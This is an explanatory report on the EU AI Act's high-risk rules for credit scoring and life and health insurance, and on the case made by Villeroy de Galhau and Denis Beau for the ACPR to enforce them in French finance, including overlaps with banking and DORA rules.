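# François Villeroy de Galhau on the EU AI Act and the ACPR's role in enforcing it in French finance

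## The governor, the ACPR and the two financial uses of AI that the law treats as high-risk

François Villeroy de Galhau was governor of the Banque de France, the French central bank, from 2015 until June 2026. The governor also chairs the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), which supervises French banks and insurers. From October 2024 he argued that the ACPR should enforce the European Union's AI Act in the financial sector, and he promised that it would add as little burden as possible. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose to people. His remarks on it were few and short. Their significance depends on how the law works and how much of a bank's or an insurer's AI it covers.

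### The governor, his deputy and the authority

Villeroy de Galhau began a second six-year term as governor on 1 November 2021 (Assemblée nationale finance committee, 2026). In February 2026 he announced that he would leave in June, roughly 18 months early (Mealha, 2026). Emmanuel Moulin took over on 2 June 2026, and as governor he also chairs the ACPR (Banque de France, 2026).

In *Broadening the horizon*, his last speech on the ACPR's annual report, Villeroy de Galhau (2026) recalled that the authority dates from 2010, took its present name in 2013 and has a staff of nearly 1,100. Its core work is prudential supervision, keeping banks and insurers solvent and able to meet their commitments. One example in the speech is the 2025 European stress test, where a scenario in which French output shrinks by 5.9% would cut the main French banks' core capital from 15.9% to 10.5% of their risk-weighted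 assets. All of them would still meet their requirements. The ACPR also has duties in customer protection and against money laundering.

Much of what the ACPR's leadership has published about AI is by Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the central bank, rather than Villeroy de Galhau. Beau signed *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector* (Beau, 2025) as "Designated Chairman" of the ACPR while Villeroy de Galhau held the chair. The Banque de France explains on its governance page that the governor appointed Beau to represent him as chairman, and Villeroy de Galhau called Beau the authority's deputy chair. Beau therefore speaks as a leader of the ACPR, but his words are not the governor's. The most detailed account of the AI Act's limits in finance comes from ACPR staff, who presented it to the industry on 1 July 2026, a month after Villeroy de Galhau had left.

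### A product-safety law in a sector built around solvency

The AI Act differs from most of the rules that the ACPR applies, which concern institutions. Beau explains that financial regulation is neutral about technology and looks at a firm's activities and organisation, whereas the AI Act is a product-safety law for every sector, meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while building a European market for trustworthy AI. As with toys or machinery in Europe, whoever makes the product must ensure that it meets the requirements before it goes on sale, and a public authority checks afterwards.

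Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system from a software company is a deployer, while a bank that builds one for its own lending is both provider and deployer. A national market surveillance authority checks whether systems on the market or in use comply with the Act, and it can order corrections. In finance, the Act gives this role to the financial supervisor by default.

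The strictest duties short of a ban fall on high-risk systems, those whose intended purpose is on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. The provider of such a system has to:

- identify and reduce its risks throughout its life;
- control the quality of the data that it learns from, and look for bias in them;
- keep technical documentation and make the system log its own operation;
- give deployers enough information to understand and use the output properly;
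- design the system so that a person can oversee it and step in;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Deployers have lighter duties, chiefly to follow the instructions, keep competent people in charge and monitor how the system behaves. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, all these rules apply to the financial uses from 2 December 2027, after a postponement.

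None of these duties concerns the bank's solvency. Suppose a scoring model turns down many reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood. The bank forgoes some profit, but its capital is safe, so a supervisor who looks only at solvency has little reason to object. Under the AI Act, the refusals themselves are the problem. ACPR staff said in their July slides, *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), that fairness is not a topic in prudential rules. They added that customer-protection law mostly tells firms when to refrain from selling or lending, while the AI Act is more concerned with people getting access. Beau accepts that the two approaches can produce different assessments of the same risk, but says the ACPR already balances several goals in its existing work. That answer is reasonable, but weighing discrimination in a statistical model is, by his own account,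 a new and technically difficult task for the authority.

### Where the Commission draws the line in lending

The list of sensitive uses is in Annex III of the AI Act, and two of its entries are specific to finance. Point 5(b) covers AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals or establish their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. (A bank that screens job applicants with AI also has a high-risk system, but under the employment heading, like any other employer.)

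The entries are a line or two each. To determine exactly what they cover, firms rely on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that comments closed on 23 June and that there is no formal timetable for adoption. The Commission's page for the guidelines offers the May text, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. Adoption would not make the guidelines binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The boundaries below are therefore the Commission's current reading, which a court could reject.

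On that reading, creditworthiness means a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe, and a credit score is any representation of it, whether a number, a rank or a label. A system that evaluates creditworthiness or produces a credit score is high-risk if it assesses people and concerns an essential service. A model that rates companies on their balance sheets therefore falls outside this category, even when the owner personally backs the loan. Mortgages and ordinary loans count as essential services, but the European Commission excludes premium credit cards, margin trading and "special loans" such as those for travel or leisure. It expects the provider to prove that a system serves only these excluded purposes.

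In July the ACPR highlighted three kinds of system that fall outside point 5(b), and the draft attaches a condition to each.

Systems used only to set a price, such as the interest rate on a loan, are not high-risk, even if they take a credit score as an input. But if the bank merges scoring and pricing into one system, the whole system is high-risk.

**Systems mainly for fraud detection** are also excluded from point 5(b). A typical example is a tool that spots forged identity papers or altered payslips. Its output may feed into the later credit assessment, as long as its main purpose is to detect fraud. The exception does not cover checks against money laundering, because the Commission does not regard them as financial fraud detection, but they fall under point 5(b) only if the bank ties them to the credit assessment.

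**Internal models used only for prudential purposes** are the hardest case. EU law allows some banks to calculate their capital requirements with their own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. A model that does nothing else is not high-risk. But under EU capital rules, such a model is also expected to play an essential role in approving credit, as the European Central Bank (2026) pointed out in its opinion on amending the AI Act. The central bank feared that one authority would examine the capital model and another the credit score, at different times, and that the two would give conflicting guidance. According to the European Commission, the answer depends on whether the bank has one system or two. A single system that does both jobs is high-risk, but if a separate scoring system takes the capital model's result as an input, only the scoring system is high-risk. This is decided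 case by case, so the exclusion gives banks less certainty than a one-line summary suggests.

### Insurance, and the person who signs off

Point 5(c) differs in that it covers pricing. An insurer's system is high-risk if it helps decide whether to offer, refuse or withdraw life or health cover, shapes terms such as exclusions and deductibles, or sets the premium. The point has no specific exception for fraud detection. The ACPR told insurers that a system used mainly to detect fraud is still high-risk if it also assesses risk or sets prices.

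The list of products matters in France because home buyers there usually take out borrower insurance, which repays the loan if they die. The Commission treats it as life insurance, so point 5(c) covers it, along with personal pensions and long-term care insurance. Point 5(c) does not cover car insurance, home insurance or insurance-based investment products, which are mainly a way to save. It also excludes tools that handle claims, although a wrongly rejected health claim can hurt a patient as much as a high premium. Beau calls the AI Act's high-risk scope in finance "fairly limited", and these exclusions support that description.

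An AI system remains high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, because the only test is the system's intended purpose. A loan officer who reviews each score does not change what the score is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, so it can hardly exempt a firm from them.

Article 6(3) contains a narrow exemption for systems that only perform a minor procedural or preparatory task, polish work that a person has already finished, or look for deviations in past decisions. A tool that sorts incoming documents into folders could qualify. The exemption excludes any system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's economic situation. According to the ACPR's summary, the activities in points 5(b) and 5(c) generally involve profiling, apart from purely preparatory tasks. Splitting a system into parts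 that look harmless does not make it exempt, because the Commission assesses components together when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

### Is a regression artificial intelligence?

All of this assumes that the system counts as AI, and nobody can say for certain whether the most ordinary kind of credit score does.

Many such scores come from logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current wave of AI. It estimates the probability *p* that a borrower will default from a handful of facts about them, *x₁* to *xₖ* (income, existing debts, missed payments):

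*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The bank finds the weights *b* by fitting the formula to past loans whose outcomes it knows. Anyone can then see from the weights how much each fact counted. Linear regression, which is simpler still, predicts a quantity as a weighted sum.

The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer, from its input, how to generate outputs such as predictions. Banks wanted the definition to exclude regression. In December 2024 Bertuzzi (2024) reported, in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*, that the Commission had told member states it did consider regression techniques AI. Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's later *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate "traditional,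 well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This can be read as excluding either regression itself or only software that makes such calculations run faster.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, took the narrow reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It relied on paragraph 45 of the guidelines, which separates tuning a system's computational performance from adjusting its decision-making model, and argued that regression used to make decisions about people does the latter. Other passages support the group. They describe supervised learning as learning a mapping from labelled examples, which includes fitting a formula to loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". But paragraph 49 excludes systems whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" can match, which banks can cite in their favour.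 In July 2026 the ACPR called the drafting ambiguous and said it left everyone concerned uncertain.

The European Central Bank wants an express exclusion for credit scoring with these models, except where they form part of a more complex AI system. It argues that regressions are transparent, that banks have long used them under close supervision, and that the AI Act's heavier duties are meant for black boxes. The argument is strong on explainability but weaker on discrimination, because a transparent formula may still sort people by a characteristic that isn't among its inputs. The ACPR's slides give an example from work by Charpentier (2024) on car insurance, in which a logistic regression predicts how often drivers file claims without using their gender as an input. With only two other variables, its predictions for men and women already differ markedly, and with about ten, it practically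 reconstructs gender.

European supervisors tried and failed to settle the matter through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act. According to the ACPR, they have since turned to Annex III, which the Commission can update, and to the consultation on the classification guidelines. If they succeed, the high-risk duties would apply to one bank's neural network but not to a competitor's regression score used for the same decisions.

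### One loan application, three tools

Take a bank that has built three separate tools for its mortgage desk. An applicant asks for €200,000.

The loan-approval score estimates a 2% chance of default and recommends acceptance. It evaluates an individual's creditworthiness for an essential service, so it is high-risk under point 5(b), even though a loan officer makes the final decision. The bank is both provider and deployer. The classification is settled if the score is a neural network, but if it is a plain logistic regression, it depends on the unresolved question of whether such models meet the Act's definition of AI. The European Commission reads the Act as exempting a score already in service before the high-risk rules start to apply, until the bank significantly changes its design.

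The rate-setting tool takes the 2% figure, adds the bank's funding costs and margin, and proposes a rate of 3.4%. It is not high-risk, although it affects the applicant's monthly payments for twenty years. It would become high-risk if the bank rebuilt the score and the rate calculation as a single system.

The fraud filter compares the applicant's payslips with known patterns of forgery. It is not high-risk either, and the bank may use its result in the credit score. The filter would be high-risk if its main purpose became judging whether the applicant can repay.

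If the bank's insurance arm then uses AI to quote a premium for the borrower insurance on the same loan, that tool is high-risk under point 5(c), even if it only sets the price.

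## October 2024: the case for making the ACPR the enforcer

Villeroy de Galhau spoke on 14 October 2024 at the yearly forum for financial technology companies (fintechs) that the ACPR runs with the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), the French markets regulator. In a short passage on the AI Act in his speech, *Forging a successful alliance between innovators and regulators* (2024), he said that the ACPR "stands ready to assume the role of market supervisor" for French finance.

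The speech is easy to miss because its page on the website of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks in Basel, carries the title of the governor's October 2023 speech, *Fintechs - at the forefront of "new frontiers"*. In the English version, "market supervisor" translates *autorité de surveillance du marché*, the AI Act's French term for a market surveillance authority. The English phrase can be misread as meaning a stock exchange regulator, which is the AMF's role.

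Villeroy de Galhau gave four reasons, of unequal strength, for making the ACPR the enforcer: the Act provides for it, almost all of France's neighbours intended to do the same, checking AI systems overlaps with prudential supervision, and the ACPR had been preparing for years.

### A default that France could set aside

Article 74(6) of the Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, does give this role to the national financial supervisor for high-risk systems that regulated financial institutions put on the market, put into service or use, provided the system is "in direct connection" with a financial service. A bank's credit scoring meets that condition, but its software for screening job applicants presumably does not, so the bank may answer to the ACPR for its scoring and to another authority for its hiring.

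As an exception, Article 74(7) lets a member state choose another authority "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination, but the article does not define those circumstances. Recital 158, in the Act's preamble, is even looser, and under it financial supervisors should have the role unless the state decides otherwise. According to the recital, the default is needed so that the AI Act is applied consistently with financial rules on governance and risk management, and supervisors can build the new checks into their existing procedures. The governor was therefore right about what the legislators expected, but he did not mention that France could decide differently.

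The same paragraph of Article 74 creates a duty towards the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. National authorities that supervise banks and also act as market surveillance authorities should tell the ECB, without delay, about anything they find that may matter for its prudential work. For example, if the ACPR discovered that a large bank's credit score relied on badly kept data, the ECB would need to know, because the bank may use the same data to estimate its own losses.

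### What the neighbours intended

The governor's claim about other countries is harder to check because he named none. It was also a forecast, made four months after the Act's adoption. The English version uses "intend to do", while the French uses the firmer *feront* ("will do").

*Market Surveillance (EU AI Act)*, a compliance glossary, lists BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, as the country's authority for financial AI. That fits the forecast, but a vendor's glossary is weak evidence. Some states may also be exceptions to the forecast. In its March 2026 opinion, the European Central Bank asked for the reporting duty to cover market surveillance authorities that oversee banks under the AI Act but aren't banking supervisors. The request makes sense only if some states had used Article 74(7) or might do so.

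Even if a complete list showed that most states follow the default, that would be little evidence that the default is a good one, although it would make a common method easier to agree on.

### How far the two jobs overlap

The governor called the synergies with prudential supervision "significant and fairly obvious". The claim has some merit, because a supervisor that already examines how a bank builds its models, where the data come from and who validates them starts with more knowledge than an authority that has never seen them.

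The European Central Bank was more cautious. It wrote that banking supervisors do not generally have the same mandate or priorities as market surveillance authorities. It also noted that supervisors may share confidential findings only where EU law expressly allows it. The AI Act lets market surveillance authorities send information to the central bank but, in the bank's view, gives it no sufficient legal basis for sending its own findings back. It warned that this would lead to repeated investigations and more reporting for banks. It drafted an amendment to allow sharing in both directions, but the consolidated Article 74 of July 2026 still contains only the duty to send information to the central bank.

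This weakens the argument most for the largest French banks, because the European Central Bank leads their prudential supervision. The argument is stronger for insurers and smaller lenders, where the ACPR would handle both prudential supervision and AI Act enforcement.

Some of the overlap is also in customer protection, which the governor did not mention. Fliche and Yang (2018), in *Intelligence artificielle*, the ACPR's first discussion paper on AI, noted that a lender must already be able to show that it assessed a borrower's solvency properly. If an algorithm makes the assessment, the lender has to explain both its general criteria and the deciding factors in a given case, a duty closer to the aims of the AI Act than capital ratio rules are.

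### The preparation, 2018 to 2022

The discussion paper came out of a task force that the governor had announced at the Paris Fintech Forum in 2018, according to the ACPR (2019). The task force included banks, insurers, fintechs, trade bodies and public authorities, among them the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Fliche and Yang found that firms already used AI widely to process documents and tackle fraud, but very little in activities that strongly affect customers, such as credit scoring. They also doubted that a human check would be enough, because an employee takes on more responsibility by contradicting an algorithm than by approving it, and may invent reasons for its output that are unrelated to how it works.

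The paper ended with 19 questions for the industry and drew 36 written responses, which the ACPR's *Intelligence artificielle* (2019) analysed. Most respondents firmly opposed new regulation and preferred that the ACPR work with academics, recruit or train AI specialists and set up audit tests. None tried to define explainability, the degree to which people can understand an algorithm's workings or results. A very small number said bias was unimportant as long as the technology improved scoring, a view the ACPR called partial and risky in the medium term.

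Workshops with volunteer firms followed, on money laundering, internal risk models and customer protection. They led to a second discussion paper in June 2020, on the governance of algorithms. In the press release, the ACPR's *Artificial intelligence* (2020), Villeroy de Galhau said he expected "a great deal" from the new consultation. The paper set four criteria for an algorithm in finance: sound data management, performance, stability and explainability. It also graded explanations by depth, on a scale that Dupont (2022), in *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*, reproduced:

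1. Observation describes what the algorithm is for and what it does.
2. Justification says why it produced a given result.
3. Approximation works out how it operates, usually by analysing the model with other tools.
4. Replication proves that it works correctly, through a line-by-line review of the code and a full analysis of the data.

The right depth of explanation depends on who needs it. A customer who suspects unfair treatment wants a reason that makes intuitive sense, while an auditor has to understand the system's architecture in detail.

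The tech sprint of June and July 2021 put this to the test. Four lenders took part, which the ACPR (2021) named as BPCE, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, Société Générale and Younited Credit. They trained nine models to predict which loans to individuals would go bad, and the ACPR presented them as black boxes. Teams of professionals and students could submit a customer's characteristics and read off the predicted risk, but they saw neither the model nor its training data. They had to explain individual predictions and the model's overall behaviour, then present their work in five minutes to a jury of Banque de France and ACPR executives. (One team did it as a piece of theatre.)

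The most prominent technique was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose the average applicant has a 5% chance of default and one applicant has 12%. SHAP might add 5 percentage points for missed payments and 3 for the length of the loan, and subtract 1 for a good income. The result is easy to read, but Dupont reported that SHAP takes a lot of computing time and that several experts question its value.

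The number of inputs, which ranged from 7 to 322, mattered more than the model's sophistication. A fairly simple model could be as hard to explain as a complex one when the teams saw it only from outside, and it was extremely difficult to work out what type of algorithm a model used. Dupont concluded that an audit needs a team with varied methods and the freedom to change approach.

Two of the models differed only in their training data. One was trained on a sample with too many defaults by customers who had no earlier banking incident, and the teams could not establish this in the time they had. They also rarely attempted the bonus question of whether the models were fair. The organisers had deliberately left accuracy and soundness out of the exercise.

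A market surveillance authority's task would be easier in one respect, because Article 74 entitles it to the provider's documentation and training data, and to the source code if that is needed to judge compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient. But it would also have to check data quality, bias and accuracy, which are among the AI Act's duties and which the sprint barely covered. The governor said that the ACPR had "already acquired expertise, especially in auditing algorithms". The published work supports that claim on explaining models, but much less on testing them for discrimination. In January 2022 Dupont still described the auditing of AI systems as "a very nascent field of research" and listed algorithmic fairness as a possible future topic.

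### The "methodological leap"

Villeroy de Galhau conceded that the role would require "a certain methodological leap" from the national authorities that took it on. He did not say what the leap involved, but he suggested a standard European method, based for example on guidance from the European supervisory authorities, the EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets.

A common method makes practical sense. Without one, a lender that uses the same scoring model in five countries could have it tested in five different ways, and the governor had acknowledged earlier in the speech that diverging readings of EU rules cost fintechs a lot of money. But the method did not yet exist when he proposed that the ACPR enforce the Act.

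That was consistent with what he had told central bankers in May 2024. In *Innovation by central banks*, Villeroy de Galhau (2024) outlined an AI "doctrine" with three principles. "Understand and master" means understanding the models and their outputs well enough to stay in control, and starting with the least sensitive data. "Buy-in" means introducing AI gradually, with training and feedback, so that staff adopt it as a complement to their own work. "Cooperate" means working with other authorities at home and abroad, including those responsible for competition, cyber resilience and "fundamental and personal rights".

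The doctrine was about central banks' own use of AI. The Banque de France was already using neural networks to help analyse how likely companies were to default. This is similar to the credit scoring that the ACPR wanted to police, except that it rates companies rather than people. In May the governor warned that central banks would be mistaken to wait for "absolute certainty" about AI. In October he told the fintechs more sharply that anyone who waits to be sure before innovating is sure to get it wrong.

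This is sensible advice for an institution trying out tools on its own files. It applies less well to a bank that scores borrowers, because much of the harm from its early mistakes falls on the people it wrongly refuses. The governor did end the October speech by saying that the dangers of technological change "must be known and controlled".

### The CNIL as an alternative

The CNIL was another candidate for a large role under the AI Act. In August 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and an adviser to the government, published a study on AI in public services at the prime minister's request. Its press release, *S'engager dans l'intelligence artificielle pour un meilleur service public* (2022), recommended a deep transformation of the CNIL into the national authority for regulating AI systems, "notably public" ones, but did not mention banks or insurers.

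Data protection authorities made their own case in July 2024 through the European Data Protection Board, the EU body that brings them together. Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities* reported the board's main argument, that these authorities already know from their work how AI affects fundamental rights. Germany's data protection authorities had made a similar appeal earlier, the news site heise reported. But the board also asked for clear procedures for cooperating with supervisors in other fields, and McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities* lists financial services among those fields. The CSNP (2024), a French advisory commission on digital affairs, recommended a third option, an independent national authority for AI.

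Nobody appears to have publicly proposed the CNIL as the enforcer for credit scoring and insurance in particular, but there is a serious argument for it. Credit scores use personal data, and the harm the AI Act targets here is unfair treatment rather than bank failure. The ACPR noted in its 2019 analysis that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is outside its remit.

The argument for choosing the ACPR over the CNIL rests partly on the text of the Act. Article 74(8) reserves some high-risk uses, such as law enforcement, border management and justice, for data protection authorities or bodies that meet the same conditions, but credit and insurance are not among them. Choosing the CNIL would also separate the AI checks from the financial supervision of the same firms, which the Act's default of using financial supervisors is meant to avoid. The CNIL would keep its powers over personal data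 even if the ACPR enforced the AI Act.

None of this gives the ACPR the CNIL's experience with fundamental rights. The best answer came from ACPR staff members Fliche and Yang, who wrote in 2018 that closer cooperation between the two authorities was probably indispensable, both to align their doctrines and to share skills and checks. The governor's May 2024 doctrine was along the same lines, but his October speech did not mention the CNIL.

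## 2025: fitting the AI Act into existing financial rules without excessive burden

Almost eleven months after the governor's offer, the French government included the ACPR in its plan for enforcing the AI Act. The finance ministry's directorates for consumer protection and enterprise published the plan as a chart dated 9 September 2025 (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025). Under the Act's essential-services heading, they made the ACPR responsible for financial services provided by financial institutions. They assigned the rest of that heading to the CNIL, along with the whole employment heading, which includes banks' recruitment software. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an online legal analysis, counted 17 authorities in the plan, with the CNIL responsible for 15 kinds of use and the DGCCRF for 14. According to the chart, the plan needed Parliament's approval.

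Villeroy de Galhau responded in *Fintechs et souveraineté* (2025), a speech given on 9 October at the next edition of the forum where he had made the offer. The speech was mostly about venture capital, digital money and technological dependence, with one paragraph on the AI Act. He welcomed the choice of the ACPR and said that, fortunately, a large part of the Act's requirements already existed in financial regulation. He promised that the ACPR would add as little as possible to firms' regulatory burden by taking a risk-based approach, which puts supervisory effort where the likely harm is greatest, and by combining this work with its usual checks wherever possible. It would also keep consulting the industry at regular meetings, the latest held on 17 September.

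He also announced a new ACPR directorate for innovation, data and technological risks, which had started work that month. It brings the staff who deal with innovative firms together with those who supervise AI and cyber risk. According to the ACPR, its director by July 2026 was Olivier Fliche, co-author of the 2018 discussion paper. This should help supervisors learn early what fintechs are building, but the same directorate has to both encourage these firms and identify flaws in their models.

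The promise was about how the ACPR would supervise firms and did not change their legal duties. A risk-based approach determines which systems the authority examines and how closely, but a lender still has to write the technical documentation for a credit-scoring system that is never inspected. Most of the relief would therefore have to come from the overlap with rules firms already follow.

### Less complexity, the same requirements

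The governor spent much of 2025 arguing for simpler financial regulation. In February he and the heads of the German, Italian and Spanish central banks wrote to Maria Luís Albuquerque, the European commissioner for financial services, to ask for a "holistic" assessment of the rules that apply to European banks (Villeroy de Galhau, Nagel and colleagues, 2025, *Joint Letter from Banque de France, Bundesbank, Banca d'Italia*). In the letter, which the Banque de France (2025) put online in March, they insisted that simplification "is not and should not be deregulation". Their priority was for every jurisdiction to implement the final part of Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, as they said the EU had done in January 2025. They complained that detailed standards and supervisory expectations pile up into layers that the legislators never agreed on.

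However, the Irish Examiner's *Central bankers want EU financial regulations eased to ‘level playing field’* predicted that the letter would support the case of politicians who blame complex banking rules for weak growth.

In *The French financial sector confronting the 2024 pivot* (2025), Villeroy de Galhau argued on 27 May that regulation had hardly choked off credit, since French private debt had risen from 113% to 136% between 2010 and 2024. He said Europe should stay firm on its objectives while "reducing complexity, not necessarily requirements". The ECB (2025) later adopted a similar principle in its recommendations on simplification, that resilience should be maintained.

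The letter does not mention AI, and the May speech mentions it only as one of several structural changes, but the idea is easy to apply to AI. A bank could keep one file on its credit score that satisfies both sets of rules, and still have to test the score for bias. It is harder to decide which objectives to stay firm on. In May the governor ranked financial stability first and competitiveness after it, but he did not rank fundamental rights, which the AI Act adds as an objective.

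### One credit score under two rulebooks

It is easiest to see how much of the Act a bank already complies with by looking at a single system, such as the mortgage score from the earlier example. Assuming the score counts as AI, the bank is both its provider and its deployer.

The HCJP, a Paris committee on financial law, examined the relevant articles in its *Rapport sur les impacts juridiques et réglementaires de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). It did so at the request of the French supervisors, with a working group of practitioners, officials, academics and lawyers. The committee found that for some duties, compliance with financial governance rules counts as compliance with the AI Act. It also found that banks may fold some other duties into processes they already run, and that neither concession applies to the rest.

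| Duty | What the bank already has | What the AI Act accepts | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Governance and internal controls under banking law | Compliance with those rules counts, except on risk management, monitoring after launch and serious incidents | Deal with the exceptions |
| Risk management | A risk function under the supervisor's eye | The bank may combine the two systems | Add risks to applicants, such as discrimination |
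| Documentation and logs | Procedure manuals and business records | The bank may keep the new documents with the old | Describe the model in detail and make it log its operation |
| Monitoring in use | Internal controls | Compliance with governance rules counts in full | Very little |
| Serious incidents | Reports of major IT incidents under DORA | If an equivalent reporting duty applies, only breaches of fundamental rights need a separate report | Detect and report those breaches |
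| Cybersecurity | Security tests and risk management under DORA | No formal equivalence | Protect the model from attacks specific to AI |
| Data quality | Controls on the data in risk models | No formal equivalence | Look for bias in the data |
| Human oversight | Credit approval procedures | No formal equivalence | Make sure that staff can understand and override the score |

The governor's claim holds up well for the first five rows. Even there, the HCJP warns that equivalence does not exempt a bank from the AI Act. Banking law does not displace the Act, and the bank has to keep the Act's aims in mind when it applies its own governance rules.

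Incident reporting rules under the AI Act and DORA, the EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, overlap only partly. If a bank's credit-scoring system crashes for two days, the bank may have to report a major IT incident under DORA. If the system runs perfectly but turns down one ethnic group far more often than others who repay equally well, there is nothing to report under DORA because no system has failed, but this may be a serious incident under the AI Act.

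Cybersecurity is harder to settle. The HCJP considers AI systems IT assets under DORA, so a bank has to include them in its existing risk framework. But it notes that DORA and the AI Act differ in purpose and scope and do not always align. The AI Act specifically requires protection against data poisoning, which a bank with well-defended servers may never have tested for. In such an attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns incorrect patterns.

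The HCJP points out that the AI Act has no exemption for systems supplied within a group. If a parent company develops the score and its subsidiaries use it, each company has to work out its own role and duties.

### The duties with no real equivalent

Bias testing is the largest addition. A bank routinely checks whether its score predicts defaults accurately, because inaccurate scores cost it money. Checking whether the errors fall more heavily on one group is a separate test, and may require data the bank does not hold. EU data protection law generally forbids processing sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. According to the ACPR, the Digital Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary.

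The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is also new. Most private companies are exempt from it unless they provide public services, but the Act expressly includes deployers of the two financial uses. Before the bank first uses its mortgage score, it has to describe:

- where the score enters the lending process, and how long and how often the bank will use it;
- which groups of people it may affect and what harm it could do them;
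- who oversees it, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The bank then notifies the market surveillance authority of the result. The bank may reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. The Commission is due to provide a template, but the ACPR's July 2026 overview did not list it among the published documents.

Registration is a smaller task. The provider of a high-risk system must enter it in an EU database before putting it into service, whereas banking law has no such register of models. A provider that relies on the exemption for minor or preparatory tasks must also register its system. The Commission proposed dropping the requirement for exempt systems, but the legislators kept it in a simplified form so that authorities can check whether the exemption applies.

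The duty to explain decisions to customers is only partly new. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a high-risk system the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but only where other EU law does not already provide that right. Fliche and Yang noted in 2018 that French lenders already had to be able to explain the deciding factors in a given case.

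The governor was right that much of the AI Act was familiar, judging by the number of duties. But the unfamiliar duties serve most of the Act's purpose. A bank could satisfy every governance rule in the table without knowing whether its score discriminates.

### What the European supervisors compared

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU body for banking supervision, published its own comparison of the AI Act with EU banking and payments law on 21 November 2025, after Villeroy de Galhau spoke. The EBA focused on credit scoring and found no significant contradictions, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports, for example, that the Act's duty to monitor a system complements banks' general duty to manage risk, its logging rules complement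 record-keeping under capital and payments rules, and its incident reporting complements reporting under DORA.

This supports the governor's position, but less than it may seem to. Two rules that don't contradict each other can still require separate work, and "complement" suggests that the AI Act adds something to the existing rules.

The nearest insurance counterpart is the opinion on AI governance that EIOPA (2025), the EU authority for insurance and pensions, issued on 6 August 2025. It differs in scope because it applies existing insurance law to AI systems *outside* the Act's prohibited and high-risk categories, according to a note by the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025). It therefore covers car insurance pricing but not the life and health insurance pricing that the ACPR would police under the Act. William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* adds that EIOPA addressed the opinion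 to national supervisors as guidance on existing law.

The subjects are nevertheless close to those of the high-risk duties: data governance, record-keeping, fairness, cybersecurity, explainability and human oversight. Beau concluded in his November 2025 article that insurance law imposes almost equivalent obligations, with two differences that he called minor. The administrative duties differ, and under insurance law the obligations are stricter for riskier systems. The second difference is significant for an insurer worried about burden, because insurance law lets it do less for a harmless tool, while the AI Act applies the full set of duties to any system it classes as high-risk.

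### How Beau developed the position

The governor's deputy had already named both methods in the governor's promise, the risk-based approach and synergies with prudential supervision, in December 2024. In *Mastering AI in the financial sector*, a speech given in Paris, Beau (2024) said the AI Act would not bring about a "Copernican revolution" for risk management in finance. He accepted that its aims differ from those of prudential rules, but said firms that already manage risks, control data and keep audit trails have relevant experience. The ACPR would use the existing principles of good governance as its standard.

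He immediately qualified this by saying that the supervisor could not just "tick boxes" and would have to check that the people in charge of the algorithms are competent and understand them. He also described explainability and fairness as entirely new problems. Explainability is a problem because models keep getting more opaque, while fairness is especially complex in lending and insurance, where firms normally sort customers into groups. Standards taken from prudential governance are of limited use for either problem, which is presumably why Beau also called for a new audit method.

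Beau (2025) was more specific in *A compass to guide us toward intelligent AI supervision*, a speech he gave in Lisbon on 27 October, less than three weeks after the governor's promise. He urged supervisors not to read the texts literally. Firms should add only the "new elements" of the AI Act, such as the risks of discrimination and opacity, to their risk management. If firms met the financial rules on governance and cyber risk, supervisors would treat the matching AI Act requirements as met. Supervisors would also share their findings and avoid redundant checks.

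This is the most practical version of the promise, but it goes further than the Act, which has no clause treating compliance with DORA as compliance with its own cybersecurity duty. In 2024, Beau himself had cited data poisoning as a weakness specific to AI. A supervisor may choose not to check the same thing twice, but that choice doesn't bind a court, which could read the duty more strictly. The plan also depends on supervisors being able to share their findings, and the European Central Bank later said it lacked a sufficient legal basis to share its own.

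As Beau described it, the ACPR would limit its checks to systems that pose significant risks and carry out "under-the-hood" inspections of the algorithms where necessary. Most firms would therefore have little contact with the authority, but a few would face a demanding technical review.

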